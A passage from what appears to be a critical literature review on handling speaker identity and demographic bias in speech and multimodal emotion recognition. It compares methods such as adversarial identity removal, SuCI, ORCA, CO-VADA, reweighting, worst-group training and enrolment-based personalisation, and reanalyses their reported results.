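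Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race on the sentiment task fell to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Larger adversaries sometimes helped with gender and age but not with race. Elazar and Goldberg advise researchers to test with a separately trained attacker and never rely on the adversary's score. The same precaution makes sense for speech. In Yeh and colleagues' depression study, for example, speakers could still be identified 67% of the time after adversarial training.

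*SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that earlier speech studies used speaker classifiers that were too weak. It combines wav2vec 2.0 with ECAPA-TDNN, a network designed to recognise speakers. On IEMOCAP speakers not seen in training, unweighted average recall (UAR) was 56.5% without adversarial training, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the entropy method.

Choi and colleagues' results for individual rounds of testing are less convincing. The paper gives an average of 62.7% for the new method on the validation speakers, but the ten scores it prints for the method average 59.6%. The plain encoder averaged 59.2% and did better in six of the ten rounds. They compared the strong speaker classifier with a weaker one only in the round where their method had its largest lead over the plain encoder. They also didn't train a new classifier to look for remaining identity information,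 so the claim that a stronger adversary removes more of it is untested.

If speakers differ in their usual emotion, an encoder cannot remove all information about who is speaking without also discarding information about emotion. Suppose four of eight training speakers are always sad and four are always happy. Features that reveal the emotion narrow the choice to four people, so a classifier can identify the speaker 25% of the time instead of 12.5%.

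### SuCI's dictionary of speakers

*Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2025, takes a different approach. Its module, SuCI, builds a description of every training speaker and gives the model a weighted mixture of these descriptions. The aim is to approximate the adjusted formula, in which a speaker's weight is their share of all clips. SuCI can be added to existing models and works in four steps:

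1. **Subject features.** A small network combines a clip's words, voice and face into a list of numbers, s. One part of the loss rewards features that identify the speaker. Another part penalises features that reveal the sentiment or humour label.
2. **Prototypes.** The average of s over all of speaker i's training clips becomes that speaker's prototype, z_i. The program updates it after each pass through the data.
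3. **Confounder dictionary.** The prototypes of all training speakers form a list.
4. **Weighted aggregation.** For a clip whose ordinary features are m, the module computes a mixture c of the prototypes:

c = Σ_i ψ_i p(z_i) z_i

ψ_i = softmax((W_q m)ᵀ(W_k z_i) / √d)

Here p(z_i) is speaker i's share of the training clips, d is the length of a prototype, and W_q and W_k are learned matrices. The attention weight ψ_i is high when the clip matches speaker i's prototype. The model then bases its prediction on W_m m + W_h c, where W_m and W_h are also learned.

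The attention weights depart from the adjustment formula, which should give each speaker the same weight for every clip, because ψ_i depends on the clip. If speakers A and B supplied equally many clips and a new clip has attention weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, A counts nine times as much as B. By Bayes' rule, the unadjusted weight P(z | X) is also proportional to p(z) times a factor that depends on the clip. SuCI's attention can therefore bring back the kind of dependence that the adjustment should remove. Chen and colleagues used almost the same aggregation for facial action units in 2022, so their method has the same weakness.

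Without the attention weights, the mixture c would be identical for every clip, so adding it would only add a constant, which an ordinary network layer can already do. Yet when *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* removed the attention weights from two of its models, the models kept 60% to 76% of their gains in binary accuracy on the three benchmarks. Most of the gain may therefore come from something other than causal adjustment, such as an extra layer or differences between training runs.

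### What SuCI's results support

The paper added SuCI to five existing models. The table shows binary accuracy without and with it. In the last column, the models were trained on MOSI and tested on MOSEI.

| Model | MOSI | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | MOSI to MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 82.6% → 83.4% | 82.1% → 83.2% | 66.65% → 67.88% | 77.6% → 80.2% |
| MISA | 81.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 83.5% | 67.34% → 68.96% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
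| Self-MM | 83.9% → 84.3% | 83.9% → 84.2% | 68.77% → 69.72% | 78.5% → 79.5% |
| MMIM | 84.1% → 84.9% | 84.4% → 85.5% | 69.53% → 70.92% | 79.6% → 82.5% |
| DMD | 83.3% → 84.6% | 84.1% → 85.8% | 68.70% → 70.84% | 80.8% → 82.4% |

All the models improved in every test. The gains were 0.4 to 1.5 points on MOSI, 0.3 to 1.7 on MOSEI, 0.95 to 2.14 on UR-FUNNY, 1.0 to 2.9 from MOSI to MOSEI, and 0.7 to 1.7 from MOSEI to MOSI. This consistency is some evidence that the gains are real, but the paper gives no variances or results from repeated training runs.

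The cross-dataset test provides the best evidence that SuCI helps with unfamiliar data. Without SuCI, models trained on MOSI were on average 4.6 points less accurate on MOSEI than the same models trained on MOSEI. With SuCI, the difference was 3.7 points. About one point of SuCI's average two-point gain in this test is therefore specific to the change of dataset, and the rest also appears when a model trains and tests on MOSEI. Even that point may not come from handling new speakers better, since the datasets differ in more than their speakers.

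The paper says that models misread certain individuals, but it reports no accuracy for individual speakers, so we can't tell whether SuCI helped the people whom the models misread most or those they already read well. The paper also doesn't test whether SuCI makes the model's final features reveal less about the speaker.

One figure in its tests of SuCI's components is almost certainly a misprint. DMD's accuracy on UR-FUNNY with random numbers in place of the prototypes is given as 84.05%, more than 13 points above the full method. In the other five tests with random prototypes, accuracy fell below that of the original model, and the text describes the effect as harmful. The intended figure may have been 64.05%.

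In another test, the researchers replaced the prototypes with clusters found without speaker labels. The models kept about one-third to two-thirds of their gains. Speaker labels therefore seem to help, but much of the benefit doesn't require them.

Wang and colleagues described speaker identity as a confounding factor in MOSI nine years before *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* appeared. The later paper doesn't cite them, and wrongly concludes that it is the first work to reveal the problem of subject variation in multimodal language tasks. It does cite Chen and colleagues, whose module already had prototypes, a dictionary and attention. Its own module, SuCI, adds only the step that separates identity from sentiment and the extension to words, voice and face together.

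### Separating voice from content

Shamsaie and Modarressi try to separate information about the voice from information about the words, without deleting either. Their test set, TRIAD, contains 120 emotionally neutral sentences, each spoken by 24 synthetic voices in ten styles such as cheerful, angry or whispered. The voices cover two genders, three age bands and four accents. Because every voice says every sentence in every style, differences in wording can't explain differences between groups.

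For each speech model, they find the eight directions in its feature space that best separate the sentences and the eight that best separate the voices. They then calculate the overlap between the two sets:

Λ = (1/m) Σ_i cos²θ_i

where m is 8 and the θ_i are the angles between the sets. Λ is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide.

Now suppose a simple weighted sum of the features, called a linear probe, produces a score. Let D be the difference between two groups' average scores for the same sentences and styles. Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that

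average D² ≥ ρ²δ²Λ / m

Here δ is the distance between the groups' average features, and ρ² is the share of the probe that lies in the sentence directions. The groups differ only along voice directions. If the voice directions are perpendicular to the sentence directions, a probe that uses only sentence directions gives both groups the same average score. The more the two sets of directions overlap, the more a change of voice shifts the score. When δ = ρ = 1, the typical D is about 0.19 for an overlap of 0.29 and about 0.10 for an overlap of 0.08.

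The proof assumes that the features are a sum of separate contributions from sentence, voice and style. It covers only linear probes, and it averages over random probes and random differences between groups, so a particular probe can have no gap even if the overlap is large. D is a difference in average scores, not in accuracy, so the theorem doesn't establish that a model with more overlap makes more errors for one group.

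Across ten speech models, the measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93 with Λ. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the disparity was also averaged over many probe directions and group differences, and the theorem nearly guarantees the result if its assumptions hold. The accent gap in how well the features separate sentences is a more independent check, and its correlation with Λ, calculated from the published table, is 0.94.

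For emotion, however, the gender gap in how well the features separate speaking styles correlates with Λ at −0.43. This is too weak to be significant with ten models, but it doesn't support the theory. It doesn't contradict the theory either, because Λ measures overlap between voice and sentence, and overlap between voice and style would be more relevant to emotion recognition.

### Repairing the overlap

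The fix, ORCA, is a small network that adjusts a speech model's features without changing the model. Three more layers learn to group clips by sentence, by voice and by style. Training penalizes overlap between the directions these layers use, and each batch contains equal numbers of clips from all 24 voices.

On WavLM, ORCA reduced Λ by 72%, from 0.29 to 0.08. The gap between accents in how well the features separated sentences fell from 0.041 to 0.019, and the gap between genders in how well they separated styles fell from 0.036 to 0.013. The features also separated voices slightly better than before, so ORCA made the groups more equal without removing information about the speaker.

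Reducing the overlap accounts for only part of the improvement. When Shamsaie and Modarressi left out the equal sampling of voices, Λ still fell to 0.10, but the accent gap fell only to 0.029. When they left out the penalty instead, the gap was 0.034. Balanced data and separate directions both seem to contribute to the improvement.

One speech generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, produced all the voices, so the team compared the results with 60 hours of real conversation. The models ranked in nearly the same order by overlap on both (rank correlation 0.93), and the gaps between groups on synthetic speech predicted the gaps on real speech fairly well (0.86).

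The repair also carried over to real recordings:

| Measure with WavLM | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, best accent group | 16.1% | 14.9% |
| Word error rate, worst accent group | 28.7% | 23.5% |
| Gender gap in UAR, CREMA-D | 4.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Gender gap in CCC for valence, MSP-Podcast | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Word errors fell for every accent group, so the narrower gap didn't come from making the best group worse. The emotion results are less certain. CREMA-D has too few actors to measure a gap of four points precisely, although comparing two models on the same actors reduces the uncertainty. ORCA's training data also included parts of the labelled real datasets, so these results don't show that it would work on a dataset it hadn't seen.

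### Related methods

Other methods target misleading cues in general and don't need speaker identities. In *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Ni and colleagues (2023) point out that in MOSEI, blue backgrounds tend to appear with positive labels and the word "movie" with negative ones. Their method trains part of the network to exploit such cues, then gives less weight in training to clips whose labels are easy to predict from them.

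Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, divide a clip's features into useful ones and shortcuts. During training, they combine the useful features with randomly sampled shortcuts and penalise the model if its prediction moves away from the correct label. Random sampling is closer to the adjustment formula than SuCI's attention, because the sampled shortcuts don't depend on the clip. But without speaker labels, nothing ensures that the shortcuts include personal habits.

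*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts SuCI's idea to predicting personality. Its dictionary has prototypes for combinations of race, gender and age instead of for individuals. Unlike the SuCI paper, it reports gaps between groups. On a set of YouTube clips, the average difference in predicted scores was 0.199, compared with 0.216 for the best earlier model. The difference between age groups was still 0.35. As with any parity measure, part of that difference could reflect real differences in the labels.

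*CF-Net* (2026), which detects ambivalence and hesitancy in video, uses a much simpler method: it subtracts each speaker's average from their voice and face features. Select-Additive Learning uses nearly the same quantity to scale its noise, but subtraction removes it directly. Calculating a new speaker's average requires some recording of that person, although *CF-Net* presents the method as needing no data about the individual.

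### When identity is worth keeping

Information about a person can help a model interpret their pitch or, as Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue, their wrinkles. But experiments that encourage a model to learn identity have had mixed results. Tu and colleagues trained one version to recognise both the emotion and the speaker. Its accuracy on new speakers was one point higher on IEMOCAP than with training on emotion alone, but 0.8 points lower on the Mandarin collection. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on IEMOCAP. Identity in the features therefore doesn't necessarily make a model worse on new people, but it does harm when the model uses it as a shortcut to the label.

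The case for removing speaker identity is strongest when identity predicts the label only by accident, as when a few film reviewers in the dataset write mostly negative reviews, and when the system will be used on people who weren't in the training data. Privacy can also justify removal, even if it lowers accuracy somewhat, but then preventing an attacker from identifying the speaker matters more than the emotion recognition score. There is less reason to discard information about a speaker's voice on a phone that the same person uses every day.

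Removing speaker identity also can't account for differences in how people express emotion, because a model that can't distinguish between two speakers can't learn that the same expression means different things in each.

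## Balancing the data, changing the objective and adapting to the person

Some remedies leave information about identity in the features but try to keep it from biasing the model's predictions. Developers can balance the training data so that identity doesn't predict the label, or change the training objective so that errors count for more in groups where the model is less accurate. They can also adapt the model to each person, using recordings of their voice.

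### Why equal numbers of women and men are not enough

Suppose a training set has 100 clips of women and 100 of men:

| | Happy clips | Angry clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Men | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The totals are equal, but a model that calls every woman happy and every man angry would be right 80% of the time. To remove this shortcut, a developer has to balance women and men within each emotion. Downsampling does this by discarding 60 happy women and 60 angry men, which leaves 20 clips in each cell. Reweighting keeps all the clips but changes how much each one counts:

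weight = (clips of that sex × clips with that label) / (all clips × clips of that sex with that label)

Clips of happy women and angry men each get a weight of 0.625, and clips in the other two cells get 2.5, so each cell counts as 50 clips. Weighting doesn't add any clips, however, and the 20 clips of angry women may come from just a few people. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin and colleagues warn that repeating clips from a small group has the same problem, because the model may overfit to those few examples.

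Downsampling discards a larger share of a dataset the more skewed it is. Balancing women and men within every emotion in AffectNet would discard about 17% of the training images, including 44% of the angry ones, based on counts by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues. If one sex has 20 times as many clips as the other in every emotion, balancing discards more than 90% of the data.

Synthetic examples can fill gaps in the training data. For instance, a voice converter can give a happy woman's clip a man's voice. But converters may also change intonation and speaking rate, so the clip may no longer sound happy. The benefit can also be narrow. The survey by Lin and colleagues cites a speech recogniser that trained on artificially accented speech and improved only on the accents in that data.

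### Converting voices with CO-VADA

*CO-VADA* (2025) chooses clips for voice conversion without using the speakers' sex, age or race. The researchers tested it on training data in which one sex had about 20 times as many clips as the other for each emotion. In one training set drawn from CREMA-D, 102 of the 107 happy clips came from women and 240 of the 252 angry clips came from men.

The method first trains an emotion classifier only until it reaches a moderate score. It assumes that a network learns the easiest patterns early, including false ones such as "women are happy". Within each emotion, it then ranks the clips by the classifier's loss. The low-loss half should mostly fit the bias, and the high-loss half should contain the clips that run against it. The method pairs clips from the two halves at random and converts each low-loss clip into the voice of its high-loss partner, keeping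 the low-loss clip's emotion and label. It then trains a new model on the original and converted clips.

The table shows the results on CREMA-D with and without the two main steps, selection and conversion. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the emotions. Selection without conversion means giving the harder clips more weight, and conversion without selection means pairing clips at random.

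| Training | Macro F1 | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.651 | 0.278 |
| Selection only | 0.659 | 0.259 |
| Conversion only | 0.652 | 0.240 |
| Both | 0.653 | 0.233 |

Voice conversion alone lowered the gap by 0.038, and selecting clips by their loss lowered it by another 0.007. The gap varied by 0.014, from 0.231 to 0.245, depending on the score at which the first classifier stopped, which is an arbitrary setting. Selection may therefore add nothing once voice conversion is in use.

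A shortage of male voices may explain why the gap didn't fall further. Even if all five of the men's happy clips were in the harder half, only about one in ten converted happy clips would have a man's voice. Men's share of the happy clips would rise from 5% to 7%, counting each clip only under its main emotion. The TPR gap for happiness was the largest of the six and barely changed, from 0.379 to 0.374. Taking the new voice from a clip with a different emotion would give far more male voices to choose from, since men supplied 80% of the clips in this training set.

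The method also narrowed the gaps on MSP-Podcast and MSP-IMPROV, although a competing method that reweights clusters of similar voices did better on MSP-IMPROV. The researchers trained and tested each model on a single dataset, so it is unknown whether the improvement would carry over to another. On CREMA-D, they also measured gaps by race and age and found a good balance of accuracy and fairness for both, but they had skewed the training data only by sex. In the results by emotion, only the parity gap for anger widened.

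### Worst-group training and fairness penalties

Because ordinary training minimises the average loss, the largest group has the most influence. Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss for group g. If the loss is 0.9 for women and 0.6 for men, only the women's loss counts until it falls to the men's level.

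A network can defeat this by memorising the small group's clips. Its training loss for that group then falls almost to zero, although it still does badly on new people from the group. An adjusted version therefore adds a term that is larger for smaller groups:

adjusted loss = max_g (L_g + λ/√n_g)

where n_g is the number of clips from group g. With λ = 4, a group of 357 clips has 0.21 added to its loss and a group of 1,419 has 0.11 added.

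Fairness penalties, such as the one in ERM-MinMaxGAP, instead add to the average loss a term that increases with inequality. This term can depend on any gap that training can reduce, such as the difference in true-positive rates.

A useless model can also satisfy a fairness penalty. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) trained depression classifiers with a penalty on features that both influenced the prediction and correlated with a sensitive attribute such as gender. At both penalty weights tested, the classifiers labelled everyone as not depressed, so recall was zero for women and men and there was no gap between them. Accuracy was 69.6%, higher than the 61% to 63% of comparable classifiers without the penalty, so reporting only accuracy and fairness would have made the penalty look successful.

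### Thirteen methods on the same skewed data

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 ways to reduce gender bias in speech emotion recognition, using the MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D datasets and two frozen pretrained models, WavLM and XLSR. They first varied the gender ratio within each emotion. As it went from 1:1 to 1:40, WavLM's TPR gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D. F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D but did not fall on MSP-Podcast.

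They compared the methods at a ratio of 1:20. This is a severe test, since even among AffectNet's angry faces there are only about 2.6 men for every woman. Eight of the methods need to know each training speaker's gender:

- Reweighting and downsampling change the influence or number of clips.
- Two versions of worst-group training, with and without the adjustment for group size, treat women and men as the groups.
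- The gap penalty adds the gaps in true- and false-positive rates to the loss.
- Two adversarial methods use one or three gender classifiers.
- BLIND gives less weight to clips from which a second network can easily detect the speaker's gender.

The other five don't use gender labels. A second version of BLIND gives less weight to clips that the main model is likely to get right. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and weights each clip by

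biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

If the biased network's loss on a clip is 0.2 and the main network's is 0.8, the clip gets a weight of 0.2. If the losses are 1.8 and 0.6, the weight is 0.75, so the main network learns more from clips that the biased one gets wrong. SiH and DisEnt work similarly, but DisEnt also mixes features from different clips. Low Variance Regularization (LVR) instead pulls the features of clips with the same emotion closer together.

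The table shows the results with WavLM.

| Method | Gender labels | MSP-Podcast F1 | MSP-Podcast TPR gap | CREMA-D F1 | CREMA-D TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Reweighting | Yes | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Downsampling | Yes | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Worst-group | Yes | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Worst-group, adjusted | Yes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
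| Gap penalty | Yes | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| One adversary | Yes | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Three adversaries | Yes | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BLIND | Yes | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| BLIND | No | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| LfF | No | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SiH | No | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| DisEnt | No | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| LVR | No | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

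Lin and colleagues call reweighting the most effective method with gender labels. They describe its F1 as comparable to that of ordinary training, which is true on CREMA-D but not on MSP-Podcast, where F1 fell by six points with WavLM and five with XLSR. The MSP-Podcast training data had only 10 clips of fearful men and 11 of disgusted women, so upweighting these groups meant that a few recordings largely determined what the model learned about them.

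The paper describes weights that depend on how frequent each gender is. If that frequency were measured over the whole dataset, every woman's clip would get the same extra weight and the correlation between gender and emotion would remain. The large drop in the gap suggests that the weights were specific to each emotion.

Downsampling closed the gap most on CREMA-D. F1 fell by only five points, even though downsampling would have left 166 of the 1,776 clips in one of the training sets.

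Worst-group training did little on MSP-Podcast, probably because it compared all women with all men. A model can have a low average loss for women and still misclassify most angry women if they are rare in the training data. Grouping by both gender and emotion would address this directly. The adjusted version was more consistent, and with XLSR it reduced the TPR gap from 0.18 to 0.14 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.25 to 0.14 on CREMA-D. F1 rose by one point on MSP-Podcast and fell by three on CREMA-D.

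Without gender labels, the gains were much smaller. With WavLM, LfF lowered the TPR gap by only 0.01 on each dataset, though Lin and colleagues name it as one of the two most robust methods. With XLSR on MSP-Podcast, LVR widened all four gaps they measured, including the TPR gap (from 0.18 to 0.25), yet they conclude that it offers the best trade-off when gender labels are missing.

*CO-VADA* also used WavLM and the same kind of skew on CREMA-D, and it started from the same baseline, so its result is directly comparable. Its gap of 0.233 is smaller than that of most methods that don't use gender labels, but larger than LVR's 0.21 and well above the 0.17 that reweighting achieved with gender labels.

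Some methods narrowed one gap and widened another. With XLSR on CREMA-D, the gap penalty lowered the TPR gap from 0.25 to 0.22 but raised the F1 gap from 0.12 to 0.14. Adversarial training greatly reduced the parity gap but more than doubled the TPR gap. However, the adversarial figures for CREMA-D seem more likely to reflect a calculation error than a real result, because they include an F1 gap of 0.66 with an overall F1 of only 0.64. Given the numbers of women and men in the test data, one sex would need an average F1 of about 0.85 or more, far above what ordinary training achieved for either.

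The comparison covers only gender, and each model was trained and tested on the same dataset. *Is It Still Fair?* did test a second dataset, and reweighting on English podcasts narrowed the gaps less reliably in Mandarin. In the same study, a fairness weighting called FairW reduced the equalised-odds gap for English anger from 0.384 to 0.242, but the difference in score between the sexes widened from three points in women's favour to ten points in men's.

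### Gains for one group at the expense of another

The trade-off can also be between attributes. Chiang and colleagues told two vision-language models to ignore gender and race when judging whether someone was depressed. The models received measurements of the person's voice and face as text, along with their gender and race. The table gives the accuracy gaps between groups, in percentage points, before and after the instruction.

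| Model | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 19.6 → 8.3 | 12.1 → 33.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 9.3 → 19.8 | 14.9 → 1.7 |

In each model one gap shrank and the other grew. The data came from only 11 people, so the exact sizes mean little. The instruction also affected much more than the treatment of groups. Qwen2-VL missed one of 24 sessions labelled depressed before the instruction was added and 15 of 20 afterwards. A simpler test would be to leave gender and race out of the prompt.

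Fairness between groups can also conflict with consistency between individuals. In *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* (2024), Chien and Lee trained models to remove differences between female and male raters' views, then checked whether clips with similar features still received similar predictions. Predictions tended to become less consistent as they used more of the disputed clips to remove gender information. The loss was generally below 4% on IEMOCAP, which had six raters, but reached about 20% on BIIC-Podcast, which had 89. The study measured individual fairness as consistency, so the result doesn't show that accuracy became more unequal between speakers.

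### Comparing people with their own normal voice

None of the methods so far gives a model information about how a particular person shows emotion. The simplest way to supply some is to normalise each feature with the speaker's own mean and standard deviation.

Suppose a woman's pitch averages 220 hertz and a man's 130, both with a standard deviation of 20. Subtracting each speaker's mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns her calm 200 hertz into −1 and his excited 160 hertz into +1.5, so the model no longer misclassifies her calm voice as the more excited one. This normalization needs no emotion labels, but it does need enough ordinary speech from each speaker to estimate the mean and standard deviation. Pepino and colleagues found that it improved results far more on the balanced recordings of RAVDESS than on IEMOCAP.

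Normalisation corrects for a speaker's usual level and range but can't capture a personal style, such as going quiet when angry. Some systems therefore add a separate output layer for each person to a shared network, but training that layer requires labelled recordings from that person. Tran, Yin and Soleymani (2023) adapt to a new person without emotion labels from them in *Personalized Adaptation with Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Continuous Emotion Recognition*. They pretrain a speech network with a learned list of numbers for each speaker, so that the network's features depend on who is talking.

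### Enrolment with a few clips

In enrolment, a person supplies a few recordings in advance, and the system uses them whenever it analyses that person's speech. The model doesn't need retraining. *Exploring speaker enrolment for few-shot personalisation in emotional vocalisation prediction* (2022) used two unlabelled clips per speaker and raised the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) from 0.634 to 0.650.

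Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024), in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition*, used one labelled clip for each emotion. A version of wav2vec 2.0 converts the new clip into a list of numbers e and each enrolment clip into a list v_i. The system then compares them and adds a weighted mixture of the enrolment clips to the new one:

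a_i = softmax(e · v_i / √d)

adapted features = e + Σ_i a_i v_i

Here d is the length of the lists. If the new clip resembles the speaker's angry clip more than their neutral one, the angry clip contributes more. SuCI uses similar attention weights, but its mixture comes from other people in the training data.

The test speakers were new to the model, and on FAU-AIBO they were children from a different school. The table compares the ordinary model with the one that used clips of every emotion. Speaker average is the mean of the speakers' individual UARs.

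| Task | Overall UAR | Speaker average | Gini index | Lowest speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO, two classes | 67.7% → 71.8% | 69.9% → 72.8% | 0.091 → 0.073 | 50.0% → 50.0% |
| FAU-AIBO, five classes | 44.3% → 45.2% | 40.6% → 42.8% | 0.160 → 0.106 | 5.3% → 18.9% |
| MSP-Podcast, four classes | 56.7% → 56.3% | 43.8% → 47.9% | 0.242 → 0.201 | 0% → 0% |

Inequality between speakers fell on all three tasks. The Gini index divides the typical difference between two speakers' scores by the average score. On MSP-Podcast, that difference shrank by only 9%, and about half of the drop in the index comes from the higher average. On the five-class task, the highest score for any child also fell, from 80.6% to 57.6%. Extreme scores often come from speakers with few clips, but inequality may also have fallen partly because scores dropped for children on whom the ordinary model did well.

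Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight the worst-served people should have. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller therefore also use a family of welfare measures from economics, in which a parameter α sets that weight. For two speakers scoring 0.9 and 0.3, the measure is their average, 0.6, when α is 0 and their geometric mean, about 0.52, when α is 1. As α grows further, the measure approaches the lower score, 0.3. On the two-class task, enrolment's advantage disappeared at high α because the lowest score was 50% for every model.

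The choice of enrolment clips may also have revealed information about the correct labels. The researchers used the first clip of each emotion that a speaker expressed in the dataset, and silence for any emotion the speaker never expressed. A model given silence in place of an angry clip could therefore learn not to predict anger for that speaker. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary model a list of the emotions that each speaker expresses.

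### What the person has to provide

Neutral recordings are the easiest to collect, but with only a neutral clip, overall UAR on MSP-Podcast fell from 56.7% to 51.0%, and the speaker average fell from 43.8% to 36.1%. The Gini index improved slightly, to 0.233, so UAR was a little more even across speakers. The better results required emotional clips with correct labels, and Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller warn that the method may fail if someone supplies mislabeled clips, by mistake or on purpose.

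Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, relax the requirement for a full set. They give a speech language model a few of the person's labelled clips as examples in its prompt. During training, the model received between zero and seven randomly chosen examples from the same speaker, so it learned to work with any number of examples and any mix of emotions.

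The dataset contains recordings of 800 Japanese speakers, each performing 50 sentences in each of seven emotions, and 79 of the speakers were kept for testing. With one or two examples, accuracy averaged over the emotions rose by two to three percentage points, whichever emotions the examples showed. The largest gain was 8.2 points. The test group is much larger than in most acted datasets, but all the speakers read neutral sentences in a quiet room and tried to make their emotions clear.

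A user could easily record such performances when setting up a device. It is unclear whether they would help the system recognize real emotion, because someone who shouts when asked to act angry may go quiet when actually angry. Spontaneous examples would be more informative, but the system would have to record the person during an angry or sad moment, and somebody would have to label the clip correctly.

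The recordings are also sensitive. Chiang and colleagues recommend that only clinical or ethically approved research projects collect facial and vocal data for assessing well-being, with informed consent and strong safeguards. Enrolment is easier to justify on a personal phone, where the clips can stay on the device and the owner benefits from better recognition for years. In a call centre, the employer would hold emotional recordings of each agent, and agents might find it hard to refuse. The average gains in these studies are modest, at most about four percentage points in Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's study, and seem a weak reason to demand such recordings from workers.
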